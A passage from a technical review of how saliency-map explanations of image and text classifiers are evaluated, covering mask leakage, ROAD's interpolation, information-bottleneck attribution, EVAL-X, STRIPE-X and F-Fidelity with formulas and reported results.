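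The argument also contains a circularity. Cai and colleagues expect integrated gradients to win because it has the better theory, and they take its win as a sign that the keep test works. But their replacement value is the same as the integrated gradients baseline, which gives that method the advantage that the linear model showed for deletion. They defend this match by arguing that a score is only meaningful relative to its baseline. That is a fair reason to judge integrated gradients this way, but a weaker reason to compare it with methods that have no baseline.

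To reduce computation, Cai and colleagues also replace retraining with fine-tuning. Their fastest version freezes all of the original network except the final classification layer, which they fine-tune with 10% of the data and 10% of the training epochs. This is about 100 times faster. It keeps the tested model closer to the one the maps describe, but it also brings back some of the problem that retraining was meant to solve, because the frozen layers were not trained on masked images. On CIFAR-10, the pixels kept using integrated gradients give 83.9% accuracy after full retraining but only 31.6% with the frozen network, where random pixels give 19.1%.

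A paired version of this test removes the pixels of largest magnitude first, so lower accuracy is better. With 90% of the pixels removed on CIFAR-10, all three gradient methods left accuracy between 19.7% and 20.3%, slightly higher than random removal did. So the sign correction did not make these methods better than random removal on CIFAR-10 at that level.

The fast version made experiments on ImageNet practical. On ResNet-50, methods with an explicit baseline generally did best. On Swin-T, a transformer, integrated gradients produced almost the same curves as a random ranking of pixels, whether the evaluator kept or removed the top-ranked pixels. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the method, not the test, and show how it can fail with the function f = (x₁ − x₂)² at the input (1, 1), with baseline (0, 0). Both features matter, since changing either one changes the output. But x₁ equals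 x₂ everywhere on the straight line between the two points, so the gradient there is zero and integrated gradients gives both features a score of zero. Adding noise along the path, which takes it off that line, made the method perform well on Swin-T.

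## Information carried by the shape of the mask

A classifier retrained on masked images can learn from the positions of the hidden pixels as well as from the visible pixels. If an evaluator paints over a horse in grey, for example, the grey patch has the shape of a horse. Class information carried by the position or shape of the hidden region is called mask leakage. Rong and colleagues analysed how it distorts retraining tests such as ROAR, and proposed a test called ROAD ("remove and debias"), whose masking operator makes the hidden region hard to find.

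### Splitting the score into three terms

Let x′ be the image after the evaluator has filled in the hidden pixels, M the binary mask that records which pixels those were, and C the class. A retrained classifier sees only x′, so the accuracy it can reach depends on I(x′; C). Rong and colleagues split this quantity as follows:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′|M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M|x′).

- I(C; x′|M) is the feature information: what the filled-in image adds about the class for someone who already knows the mask. This is what the evaluator wants to measure.
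- I(C; M) is the mask information: what the mask reveals about the class by itself, without any pixel values.
- I(C; M|x′) is the mitigator: what the mask would still add for someone who has already seen the filled-in image. The formula subtracts it because the classifier never gets that part.

The information that M and x′ together carry about C can be added up in two orders. Starting with the mask gives I(C; M) + I(C; x′|M), and starting with the image gives I(x′; C) + I(C; M|x′). The identity follows because both sums equal the same total.

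Rong and colleagues illustrate the problem with a task in which the class is the side of the image, left or right, where an object lies. A reasonable saliency map highlights the object, so in MoRF order the evaluator hides it. Hiding it with a grey fill removes no class information, because the new classifier can predict the class from which side is grey. If both sides are equally common, the mask information is 1 bit and the other two terms are zero, so I(x′; C) is also 1 bit. Accuracy stays at 100%, so a good map gets the worst possible score.

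Suppose the evaluator could paint in a perfect background instead. Every filled-in image would be empty, whichever side the object had been on. The mask information would still be 1 bit, but the mitigator would also be 1 bit, so the two would cancel and accuracy would fall to 50%, as it should.

The grey fill causes trouble because it is recognisable. If hidden pixels get a value that no visible pixel has, anyone can read the mask off the image, so H(M|x′) = 0. The mitigator lies between zero and H(M|x′), so it is also zero. It therefore can't offset the mask information, and I(x′; C) is at least as large as the mask information, however little information the visible pixels contain.

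In LeRF order, leakage raises a map's score because high accuracy counts in the map's favor. Rong and colleagues describe a nonsensical map that has the evaluator hide pixels at the top of the image for one class and at the bottom for the other. A retrained classifier can reach perfect accuracy from the mask alone. A leaky map therefore tends to score badly in MoRF order and well in LeRF order, which could explain why the two orders often rank maps differently.

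The split is less clear when the mask and the pixels carry the same information. Suppose the object in the left-right task casts a shadow that stays visible after a perfect background fill. The new classifier can predict the class from the shadow's pixels. But the shadow adds no information once the mask is known, so the feature information is zero and the formula assigns the whole bit to mask information. This is another case of the redundant-copy problem, with the mask as one of the copies.

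### A classifier that saw only masks

Rong and colleagues measured how much class information real masks carry by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 masks alone. Each input marked the pixels that a saliency map ranked highest but left out their values. They tested eight kinds of map: integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, each alone and combined with each of SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Accuracy reached almost 80% with masks from integrated gradients plus SmoothGrad, compared with about 85% for a ResNet-18 trained on the full images.

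Fano's inequality, a standard limit on how often a guess can be right, implies that 80% accuracy on ten equally common classes requires at least 1.97 of the label's 3.32 bits of information.

Rong and colleagues also checked the mitigator by training a network of three convolutional layers to predict whether the evaluator had replaced each pixel. When the fill was the mean colour, the network made almost no errors. The mask can therefore be recovered from the image, so the mitigator is close to zero.

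The masks probably reveal so much for two reasons. Saliency maps often follow an object's outline, and each map explains the prediction of a network that has processed the whole image and is usually right, so the mask can encode that prediction. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) had earlier described an extreme case, in networks trained to select the important features of an input. If the labels are free of noise and there are at least as many features as classes, such a network can signal the class by selecting a single feature, such as the first pixel for cats and the second for dogs. A second network trained on these selections can then predict the class without using any pixel values. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, call such explanations "encoding" because they predict the class better than the selected values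 alone would allow.

The mask's outline can also matter more with some fills than with others. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) tested masks that cover whole objects. For classes with a distinctive shape, such as sunglasses and obelisks, a black or grey fill lowered accuracy much less than the paper's own method, layer masking, did. Layer masking carries the mask through the layers of the network, and it depended least on the mask's shape.

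Leakage also makes the random baseline unfair under retraining. A random mask is independent of the class, so its mask information is zero, while a mask from a real saliency map nearly always leaks some information about the class. This may partly explain why gradient maps did worse than random under ROAR, along with the negative scores that Cai and colleagues blamed.

The mask-only experiment shows that the mask would be enough for a high score, but not that a retrained network relies on it, so Rong and colleagues go too far in concluding that the pixel values do not play an important role in the evaluation. The visible pixels may be nearly enough too. When Cai and colleagues hid a random 90% of the pixels in CIFAR-10 images, the mask carried no information, and retrained networks still reached 63.3%. Retrained networks also seem to use the mask's information imperfectly. When the pixels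 ranked highest by integrated gradients plus SmoothGrad were hidden, the networks never scored above 76%, although each could in principle have recovered the mask and matched the best mask-only result.

### Filling the gaps from neighbouring pixels

An evaluator cannot remove the class information from a mask without changing the map under test, so the alternative is to stop that information from reaching the classifier. The leak is the mask information minus the mitigator, which equals I(x′; M) − I(x′; M|C). It is therefore at most I(x′; M), the information that the filled-in image x′ contains about the mask M.

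Rong and colleagues call the ideal fill "minimally revealing". The filled-in image and the mask should share almost no information across the whole dataset, and none among images of the same class. Sharing none across the whole dataset is usually impossible, because when the image and the mask both depend on the class, each carries some information about the other.

Their practical approximation is noisy linear imputation, where imputation means filling in missing values. It treats every hidden pixel as a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

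x(i, j) = 1/6 × (sum of the four direct neighbours) + 1/12 × (sum of the four diagonal neighbours).

Each of the four direct neighbours gets a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones get half that, 1/12 each, because they are two steps away on the pixel grid instead of one. The weights add up to 4/6 + 4/12 = 1.

If all eight neighbours are visible, the formula gives the answer at once. If some of them are hidden too, their values are also unknown, and the evaluator has to solve the equations for all hidden pixels together. Take an image with a vertical edge, where every pixel is 0.8 to the left of the edge and 0.2 to the right. The evaluator hides two adjacent pixels, a just left of the edge and b just right of it. The visible neighbours contribute 0.567 to a and 0.267 to b, which leaves

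a = 0.567 + b/6,

b = 0.267 + a/6.

The solution is a ≈ 0.63 and b ≈ 0.37. Large gaps produce thousands of such equations, but each one involves only a pixel and its neighbours, so a computer can solve them quickly.

The last step is to add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Without the noise, every filled pixel would exactly equal the weighted average of its neighbours, and a network could learn to detect that pattern.

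The method works because neighbouring pixels are similar. On CIFAR-10, the correlation is 0.89 between direct neighbours and 0.82 between diagonal ones. When Rong and colleagues trained their small network to detect replaced pixels, it made far more errors on interpolated images than on mean-filled ones, though interpolation still fell short of the ideal.

A generative adversarial network trained to fill in realistic content hid the mask even better. Rong and colleagues advise against using one because it takes a lot of resources to train and tune, and can add features that the original image lacked. In one of their examples, it added new patterns to a dog's body. It also produced visible artefacts when most of the pixels were missing.

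### Consistency and runtime

ROAD uses noisy linear imputation and evaluates the original classifier without retraining it. Rong and colleagues support this approach by arguing that, with this imputation, the rankings of saliency maps under the MoRF and LeRF orders are more consistent with each other, and retraining hardly changes them.

Their test of the first argument ranks the eight maps at every share of hidden pixels and computes the Spearman correlation between the MoRF and LeRF rankings. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. With a mean fill and retraining, the SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients ranked last of the four versions in MoRF order and first in LeRF order, as one would expect of the map whose masks leak the most information. With interpolation, the four versions ranked the same in both orders, with SmoothGrad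 first.

The correlations for all eight maps are below. "Generated" is the fill from the generative adversarial network, and Food-101 is a dataset of higher-resolution photographs of dishes.

| MoRF against LeRF | CIFAR-10 | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained, fixed value | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| Retrained, interpolated | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| Retrained, generated | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Not retrained, fixed value | 0.01 | 0.32 |
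| Not retrained, interpolated (ROAD) | 0.58 | −0.03 |
| Not retrained, generated | −0.07 | −0.44 |

On CIFAR-10, interpolation takes the two orders from no agreement to moderate agreement, with or without retraining.

The second argument has stronger support. The rankings before and after retraining correlate at only 0.15 in MoRF order and 0.09 in LeRF order with a fixed value. The correlations rise to 0.84 and 0.94 with interpolation, and on Food-101 they are 0.81 in both orders. An evaluator who uses interpolation can therefore skip retraining without changing the ranking much.

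Skipping retraining cut the time to evaluate integrated gradients on CIFAR-10 from 3,903 seconds with ROAR to 33.3 seconds with ROAD on the same graphics card. Replacing the removed pixels with a fixed value, also without retraining, took 18 seconds, so ROAD's interpolation roughly doubles the runtime.

These figures come from the conference version. A preprint from earlier that year, *Evaluating Feature Attribution* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), has slightly different ones: MoRF–LeRF correlations of −0.09 and 0.01 with a fixed value and 0.59 and 0.54 with interpolation, agreement with retraining of 0.86 and 0.95, and runtimes of 5,986 and 42 seconds. The preprint's text gives the first correlation as −0.05, which contradicts its table.

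### What interpolation restores

In the edge example, the original pixels were 0.8 and 0.2, and interpolation replaced them with 0.63 and 0.37. The edge is weaker but in the same place. If a map ranked those two pixels highest because the classifier relies on that edge, the evaluator has removed only part of the information the map identified. In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) make the general objection that ROAD gives a pixel a substantial new value instead of dropping it, and nothing guarantees that the new value has a neutral effect on the prediction.

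Interpolation computes the new values from the visible pixels, the mask and random noise. An image with a recognisable grey fill already contains those pixels and the mask, so by the data processing inequality, the interpolated image cannot have more mutual information with the class than the grey one. Interpolation can, however, make the information easier for an existing classifier to use.

Both effects appear in the accuracies that Rong and colleagues report for integrated gradients plus SmoothGrad on CIFAR-10, with the top-ranked pixels hidden:

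| Share hidden | Retrained, fixed | Retrained, interpolated | Not retrained, fixed | Not retrained, interpolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74.9% | 69.7% | 44.1% | 67.7% |
| 50% | 75.0% | 67.5% | 14.7% | 45.6% |
| 90% | 65.2% | 60.4% | 10.9% | 24.6% |

Filling in hidden pixels by interpolation instead of with a fixed value lowers the accuracy of retrained networks but raises that of the original network. With 50% of pixels hidden, the original network's accuracy triples. Part of this gain is desirable, because interpolation removes grey specks that are unfamiliar to the original network. Another part comes from reconstructing evidence that the evaluator meant to hide. The accuracies don't show how large each part is.

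The retrained networks lost only 5 to 7 percentage points in these rows when the mask was hidden. They should have lost much more if they had depended mainly on information leaked by the mask. Either the interpolated images still reveal a good deal about the mask, or most of the 75% came from visible pixel values.

Interpolation does not remove ROAR's bias towards block-shaped masks, because it restores scattered pixels easily but fills the middle of a large gap with a featureless blur. This would help explain why blurring the maps improved ROAD scores about as often as ROAR scores in the experiments by Song and colleagues. Blurring each map changed the mask that the evaluator derived from it, and a better way of filling in the removed pixels cannot undo that change.

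ROAD can still separate maps that differ a lot. With half of the pixels hidden and no retraining, integrated gradients plus SmoothGrad gave 45.6% accuracy when the highest-ranked pixels were hidden (MoRF order) and 81.0% when the lowest-ranked were hidden (LeRF order), as expected of a faithful map. Guided backpropagation plus SmoothGrad gave 64.8% and 59.7%. Hiding its highest-ranked pixels reduced accuracy less than hiding its lowest-ranked ones, which is hard to reconcile with a faithful map.

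### Agreement is weak evidence of correctness

Rong and colleagues suggest that leakage causes much of the disagreement between MoRF and LeRF. Their results with the generative network count against this. The network's fill hides the mask best, so it should have produced the best agreement, but on CIFAR-10 the correlation was only 0.32 with retraining and −0.07 without. Artefacts in the generated images may be the cause. If so, agreement also depends on properties of the fill other than how well it hides the mask.

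Leakage is an even less likely explanation when the classifier isn't retrained. The original network has not learned which mask shapes go with which classes, yet when removed pixels are filled with a fixed value, its MoRF and LeRF rankings were as unrelated to each other as those from retrained networks. Interpolation probably helps in this setting by making the images look more normal to the network.

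The improvement also did not extend to Food-101. Without retraining, interpolation lowered the correlation from 0.32 to −0.03, so ROAD was less consistent on this dataset than the crude test it was meant to replace. Rong and colleagues acknowledge the decrease in an appendix and attribute it to noise, since the curves for the different maps lie close together. They may well be right, but if so, the curves can't support a ranking of the maps either.

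Two tests can agree without either being correct. If an evaluator mistakenly scored every map by how closely it resembles the object's outline, the MoRF and LeRF rankings would agree perfectly but would have nothing to do with the classifier. Rong and colleagues compared ROAD with the old deletion test, which replaces pixels with a fixed value and doesn't retrain the classifier. On CIFAR-10, ROAD's LeRF ranking had a correlation of 0.81 with the old test's ranking but only 0.58 with ROAD's own MoRF ranking. Judged by agreement alone, the old test would seem better than ROAD's MoRF test, which corrects it.

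MoRF order mostly tests whether the top of a ranking is right, while LeRF order tests the bottom. A map can be good at finding irrelevant pixels without ordering the relevant ones well, so disagreement between the two orders is not always a fault. Rong and colleagues make this point and say that perfect agreement might not be desirable.

Duan and colleagues tested a different kind of consistency by applying ROAD to eight saliency methods in two settings, a ResNet-18 trained on satellite and aerial photographs and an Inception-v4 trained on Food-101, using both removal orders in each. None of the correlations between the four rankings exceeded 0.8, their threshold for strong agreement. This is a good reason not to generalise from one ROAD ranking, but it is weak evidence about whether ROAD is accurate, because the settings differ in both model and data and a saliency method may be more faithful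 in one than in the other. The correlation of 0.61 on CIFAR-10 would also have fallen below the 0.8 threshold.

Researchers still use ROAD as a safeguard. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses it as a "leakage-aware" check of a new saliency method on ImageNet. In MoRF order, the new method scored best on one of three classifiers and came within about 0.001 to 0.003 of a competitor on the other two. Standard deviations across random seeds were as large as 0.003, so the test doesn't clearly distinguish the two methods on those two classifiers.

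Cases where the right answer is known would give better evidence. Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) tried to construct one in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*. They drew points with 64 features from two clusters, one centred on +1 in every feature and the other on −1, and trained a small network to tell the clusters apart. They then took the network's gradient, which gives the correct direction between the clusters, and mixed it with increasing amounts of noise. ROAR and ROAD, both with retraining, gave the noisy versions the same scores as the clean one because the features are redundant. A single feature is enough to classify about 97% of the points, so accuracy hardly falls until the last features are removed.

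This is less of a failure than it seems, because all 64 features are equally informative. Every order of removing them is therefore equally good, and a test of rankings should score them all the same. The noise spoils the direction of the gradient, which ROAD was not designed to measure. Park and colleagues' own test does measure it, by shifting each input against the direction of the map and using a generative model to make the result realistic again. They concede that removing individual pixels is acceptable if the aim is only to rank them.

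Their results on real images are more troubling for ROAD. They retrained networks after interpolation on MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures, and CIFAR-10, and every saliency method scored worse than random. Hiding the mask better did not remove this anomaly, which had also appeared under ROAR. Easy reconstruction can't fully explain it, because random pixels are also scattered and just as easy to fill in. Some leakage may remain, or strongly negative pixels may have stayed visible because the evaluators hid the highest-scoring pixels first.

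## Estimating retained information with a trained model

Interpolation makes the hidden region harder to find, but it doesn't measure how much information is left in the image. Two lines of work try to estimate that amount directly. One adds noise to features instead of deleting them, because information theory gives a limit on how many bits can get through noise. The other trains a predictor on inputs with random parts hidden, so it can estimate the class from what remains visible.

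### Noise with a price in bits

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, put an information bottleneck into a network that is already trained. They choose a layer partway through and replace its activations R with

Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε.

Here ε is Gaussian noise with the mean μ and standard deviation σ that the activation has across images. Every activation has its own λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the activation passes unchanged, and at λ = 0 the later layers receive only noise. For each image, Schulz and colleagues keep the network's weights fixed and adjust the λ values to minimise the classification loss plus β times the information let through. One map takes 100 runs of the model.

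The information let through is the mutual information I(R; Z). Calculating it exactly would require P(Z), the distribution of the noisy activations over all possible images, which is out of reach. Schulz and colleagues substitute a simple distribution Q(Z), in which every activation is an independent Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence D(P‖Q) measures how far a distribution P is from another distribution Q, and it is never negative. The substitution gives

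I(R; Z) = E[D(P(Z|R) ‖ Q(Z))] − D(P(Z) ‖ Q(Z)).

The first term is easy to compute because both of its distributions are Gaussian. The second is unknown, but leaving it out can only make the result too large, so the first term is an upper bound on the information.

For one Gaussian activation with λ = ½, signal and noise have equal variance, so the true information is ½ log₂(1 + 1) = 0.5 bits, while the bound gives 0.64 bits. The bound is higher because Z has only half the variance that Q assumes. In a real layer, activations also share information, which the bound counts more than once.

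If a region scores zero, the later layers received only noise from it. If they still predicted the class, the region wasn't necessary for that prediction. Schulz and colleagues add that the network may still use the region when there is no noise. For example, if a photograph shows two dogs, the bottleneck may discard one of them.

The number of bits measures how much information from the activations is retained, not how much of it predicts the class. At the value of β that Schulz and colleagues preferred, the bound for ResNet-50 averaged about 0.1 bits per activation. The layer has about 400,000 activations, so the total is tens of thousands of bits, whereas a label for one of 1,000 classes contains at most 10.

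Fitting the noise to each image also raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.0% to 98.4%. Schulz and colleagues attribute this to the bottleneck suppressing evidence against the correct class. But the fitting uses the correct label, so λ can carry information about the label into the network. When they instead trained a second network to predict λ from the image alone, accuracy never rose above 76.1%, so most of the gain seems to come from the label.

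They tested the maps on ImageNet by masking image tiles and measuring the area between the LeRF and MoRF curves. They also measured the share of top-ranked pixels that fell inside a box around the object. Guided Grad-CAM in the table combines Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation.

| | ResNet-50, masking | VGG-16, masking | ResNet-50, box | VGG-16, box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
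| Integrated gradients | 0.401 | 0.420 | 0.372 | 0.396 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 | 0.510 | 0.465 | 0.399 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.565 | 0.555 | 0.468 | 0.419 |
| Information bottleneck | 0.572 | 0.582 | 0.620 | 0.593 |

These masking scores are for tiles of 8 × 8 pixels. With 14 × 14 tiles, guided Grad-CAM was slightly ahead on ResNet-50. I wouldn't

 read much into the narrow lead on masking, because Schulz and colleagues tuned their own method on that score and gave the rival methods their published settings. The lead on boxes is much larger, but a box shows where the object is and not what the network used. Neither test checks whether the number of bits is right.

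### Moving the bottleneck to the input

Enlarging a map from a middle layer to the size of the image makes it blurry. It also makes sense only in a convolutional network, where each position in a layer corresponds to a region of the image. An earlier layer would give a sharper map, but Q fits early layers badly. The bound then overestimates the retained information, and the optimisation obscures useful features with noise. Zhang, Khakzar and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, give an example in which a broom fades from the map as the bottleneck moves towards the input.

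Their method, InputIBA, starts by fitting the original bottleneck at a deep layer, where the Gaussian assumption is reasonable. It then looks for a noise mask λ_G on the pixels that would produce the same distribution of deep activations. Last, it fits the final pixel mask Λ, which again trades classification loss against information. This time it measures the information relative to what λ_G already lets through. For a pixel with value x, mean μ and standard deviation σ, the cost in natural-log units is

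ln[(1 − λ_GΛ)/(1 − Λ)] + [(1 − Λ)² + (Λ − λ_GΛ)²(x − μ)²/σ²] / [2(1 − λ_GΛ)²] − ½.

Consider a pixel one standard deviation above its mean, with Λ = 0.9. If λ_G = 0, the formula reduces to the original bound and gives 3.2 bits. If λ_G = 1, it gives zero, although nine tenths of the pixel's value gets through. The formula is a sensible way to steer the search towards pixels that matter to the deep layer, but its result is no longer an upper bound on the information that passes. A result of zero therefore no longer means what it did for Schulz and colleagues.

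Averaged over 2,000 ImageNet images, InputIBA did best on deletion and insertion. On a test of how tightly a map concentrates inside the object's bounding box, it scored 0.476, against 0.356 for the original bottleneck and 0.421 for guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation's score is a reason to distrust the test, since Zhang and colleagues themselves cite evidence that this method reconstructs image features instead of explaining the prediction.

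In a ROAR test on CIFAR-10, Grad-CAM and a method that searches for smooth masks scored slightly better than InputIBA. The gap closed when Zhang and colleagues smoothed the InputIBA maps, which fits what Song and colleagues later found, that blurring improves ROAR scores. InputIBA also works on a recurrent network for movie reviews, where the original bottleneck marked almost every word as important. It takes 24 seconds to produce one ImageNet map on a single graphics card.

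### How a selection can give away the answer

Some methods train a selector network to pick the important features. In L2X and INVASE, the selector takes the whole input and passes a few features to a predictor, which predicts the label. Training rewards the pair for correct predictions and limits the number of features with either a penalty or a fixed maximum.

As in the earlier example with cats and dogs, the selector can signal the class through the position of a single pixel. This is mask leakage, but here the training encourages it. Suppose there are four equally common classes, the border of every image is black, and the selector shows a different border pixel for each class, such as the third for class 3. The pixel's value carries 0 bits about the class, but its position carries 2, so the predictor can always identify the class. A 28 × 28 image has 784 pixels, so the choice of one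 pixel could convey up to 9.6 bits, while distinguishing ten digits takes only 3.3.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* also describes a subtler failure, in which the explanation omits a feature that determines which other features matter. For a patient with chest pain, an abnormal level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, may mean that a heart scan best predicts survival. If the level is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. The selector can use the troponin level to select only the scan or only the X-ray. That selection indicates to the predictor whether troponin is abnormal, so the explanation never has to include troponin.

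### A separate predictor trained on random masks

EVAL-X, the test from the same paper, breaks up this partnership. It trains a separate predictor q on inputs in which each feature stays visible with probability ½, regardless of the input or the label. Training maximises

E[log q(y | visible features)].

Because the masks are random, their shapes carry no information about the class, so the predictor can use only the visible values. The log score is highest for the true probabilities, so an ideal predictor learns P(y | x_S), the label distribution given the features in S, for every subset S. In the border example, it has seen a black third pixel equally often with all four classes, so it gives each class 25%, and accuracy falls from 100% to 25%. ROAR can't detect the selector's trick because it trains on the selector's own masks and can learn the code.

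Sarpong and Commey list a closely related quantity, a model's expected output given the observed features, among the standard ways to define a prediction from part of an input. This quantity is hard to estimate with a single network because, as they point out, it requires estimating conditional expectations in many dimensions.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* compares the accuracy of each method's own predictor with EVAL-X's accuracy on handwritten digits. REAL-X, the paper's own method, trains its selector against a predictor that has learned from random masks. BASE-X, a control, uses similar optimisation but trains the selector and predictor together.

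| | Own predictor | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X (one pixel) | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X falls almost to chance, which is surely right for a single pixel. But a random mask on 784 pixels shows about 392 of them and rarely fewer than 350, so EVAL-X had effectively never trained on one-pixel inputs. In a separate check, EVAL-X performed similarly to individual models each trained on one subset of features, but such a check can cover only a tiny share of the 2⁷⁸⁴ pixel subsets of a digit image.

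The paper also used 5,600 chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. Under EVAL-X, L2X's accuracy dropped from 75.0% to 54.0% and BASE-X's from 74.3% to 51.7%. REAL-X again did best, but it has an advantage here because its predictor is trained in the same way as the evaluator.

The radiologists' judgement was more independent. Two of them looked at the selections for 50 X-rays, in random order, and ranked the methods by whether the selected regions were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. The average rank was 1.08 for REAL-X, 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X. The study is small and measures usefulness to a doctor, but the gaps are large.

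### Encoding that EVAL-X misses

Puli and colleagues defined encoding formally. An explanation encodes if knowing that the method selected exactly those features gives more information about the label than the features' values alone. In symbols, let e(x) be the selection and v a particular set of features. The explanation encodes if, with positive probability, y depends on the event e(x) = v even after conditioning on x_v.

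Their example uses three fair coin flips, a, b and c. If c = 1, the label equals a with probability 0.9, and if c = 0, it equals b with probability 0.9. The explanation shows a when c = 1 and b when c = 0, but never shows c. Someone who sees only that a = 1 should give the label 1 a probability of 0.7, the average of 0.9 and 0.5. The explanation encodes because someone who also knows that the method selected a can infer that c = 1 and raise that probability to 0.9.

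An ideal EVAL-X gives this explanation an average log score of

0.9 ln 0.7 + 0.1 ln 0.3 ≈ −0.44.

Showing c together with the relevant flip would score −0.33, the best possible, and would not encode. Puli and colleagues prove that no selection with the best possible score encodes, a property they call weak detection. At that score, the selected values predict the label as well as the full input does, so the selection itself can't add any information about the label.

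But an explanation that always shows only c scores −0.69, the same as guessing, so it ranks below the encoding explanation even though it doesn't encode. EVAL-X therefore fails what Puli and colleagues call strong detection, which requires every non-encoding explanation to score higher than every encoding one. ROAR fails even weak detection. When c = 1 and a is hidden, the remaining flips carry no information about the label, so the encoding explanation gets ROAR's best score.

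Strong detection is a debatable standard because it ranks a useless constant choice above an explanation that always shows the relevant flip. But Puli and colleagues are right that hiding c could lead a user to conclude that c doesn't matter.

The same example shows a problem with measuring EVAL-X by accuracy. When the evaluator is given a = 1, it predicts the label 1 with 70% confidence but is right 90% of the time. That equals the best accuracy possible with all three flips, so accuracy does not reveal the encoding. *Have We Learned to Explain?* relies on accuracy and a ranking measure, and its artificial data include a feature that plays the role of c. On one dataset, L2X selected that feature 24.3% of the time and REAL-X always did, yet their accuracies under EVAL-X were 68.4% and 68.6%.

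Puli and colleagues built an image version with four patches, in which the colour of the left-hand patches determined which of two animal pictures supplied the label. An explanation that signalled the class purely by position scored −0.69 under EVAL-X, so the test detected it. An explanation that showed the relevant animal without the colour also encoded, but it scored −0.41, better than the −0.61 for always showing the same animal patch. When they limited REAL-X to one patch, it encoded in this second way on the whole dataset. A method designed to prevent encoding can still encode if it is limited to too few features.

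Their remedy, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score. The penalty is α times the estimated information that the selection of features adds about the label once the values of those features are known. With α = 20, all the encoding explanations in the image test scored below the others. However, the α the proof requires depends on how strongly an explanation encodes, so no fixed value is guaranteed to catch very weak encoding.

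They also asked the language model Llama 3 to judge invented reviews and list every word it had relied on. Some reviews ended with an instruction to swap the adjectives for the day and the movie. In over 70% of cases, the model listed the adjective that described the movie but not the sentence that determined which adjective applied. Its STRIPE-X score was −2.78, well below the −0.69 threshold for encoding.

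An imperfect evaluator is even easier to fool. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) highlighted the words in each movie review that were most typical of the label a classifier predicted, using nothing else about the classifier. EVAL-X reached 83.7% accuracy with 10 words and 92.4% with 100, almost the same as the classifier's 92.5%. They had set a 10% drop as the sign of encoding, so these explanations passed. With a single word, accuracy was only 61.5% and the test caught them. But someone with access to the evaluator could search each review for one word that produces the desired answer.

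### Fine-tuning the model under test

EVAL-X measures how well the visible features predict the label. Puli and colleagues note that it can describe a model if the labels are that model's predictions. Even then, it doesn't show which of two redundant features the model uses. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) tests the model more directly by fine-tuning a copy of it on inputs with randomly chosen features removed, up to a fraction β. Because the random masks don't depend on any saliency map, the copy can't learn to infer the label from which features a map selects, and the same copy can be used to evaluate every map.

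The test then removes a random part of the top-ranked features and measures the drop in accuracy, with a matching test for the low-ranked ones. It never removes more features from an input than were removed during the copy's training. Suppose an input has 1,000 features, β is 0.1, and the evaluator wants to remove half of the top 300. The limit is 100 features, so the test removes 100 of the 300 instead of 150. Even within this limit, removals confined to one part of an image may look different from removals scattered across it.

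Zheng and colleagues checked F-Fidelity against a known ranking, which they created by adding random changes to a saliency method in steps to make it progressively worse. F-Fidelity recovered this ranking better than earlier tests did on images, text and time series. This is better evidence than agreement between two tests, but it depends on the original maps being good. Random changes also make a map rougher, so a test that only measures smoothness might recover the ranking too.

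Changing the model has the same drawback as in ROAR. Fine-tuning can teach the model to use a redundant feature that the original model did not use, so a map that is faithful to the original may get a poor score.

Testing the unchanged model has its own weakness, because its response to masked inputs may have little to do with its normal behaviour. Hsia and colleagues demonstrated this with a wrapper that recognises masked reviews and changes the output only for those. Predictions on whole reviews stayed the same, but the average fall in the model's confidence after removing randomly highlighted words rose from 0.01 to 0.65. A fall that large would normally count as strong evidence that the model relied on the highlighted words.

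*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) resolves the conflict by fine-tuning the language model RoBERTa on masked text before anyone uses or explains it, so the saliency maps and the test concern the same model. Performance did not fall on any of 16 datasets. This approach doesn't help with a model already in use unless its owner is willing to replace it.

### One estimator for every mask

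All these methods assume that a trained network makes nearly the best possible use of whatever the mask leaves visible. The bottleneck methods rely on a classifier that was never trained with noise in its layers. EVAL-X and F-Fidelity train their networks with missing features, but a single network has to handle an enormous number of masks.

If the mask is the same for every input, a poor predictor underestimates the information in the visible features, because its average log score is lower than the ideal predictor's. If the mask depends on the input, the estimate can be too high or too low. Puli and colleagues imagine an evaluator that wrongly predicts class 1 with certainty when given only one noise feature, and class 0 when given only another. A selector with access to the label can show whichever noise feature triggers the right prediction, and so get a perfect score without showing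 any real evidence. Guarantees that don't need an optimal estimator require a different setup, in which feature selectors compete against each other.

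## The smallest adversarial change to selected features

The tests so far hide features or cover them with noise, which means accounting for whatever replaces them. In *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation Through Robustness Analysis*, Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020) instead look for the smallest change to a chosen set of features that makes the model predict a different class. If a tiny change is enough, the model depends heavily on those features near this input. The size of the change is a distance, not a number of bits, so it measures the model's response rather than predictive information.

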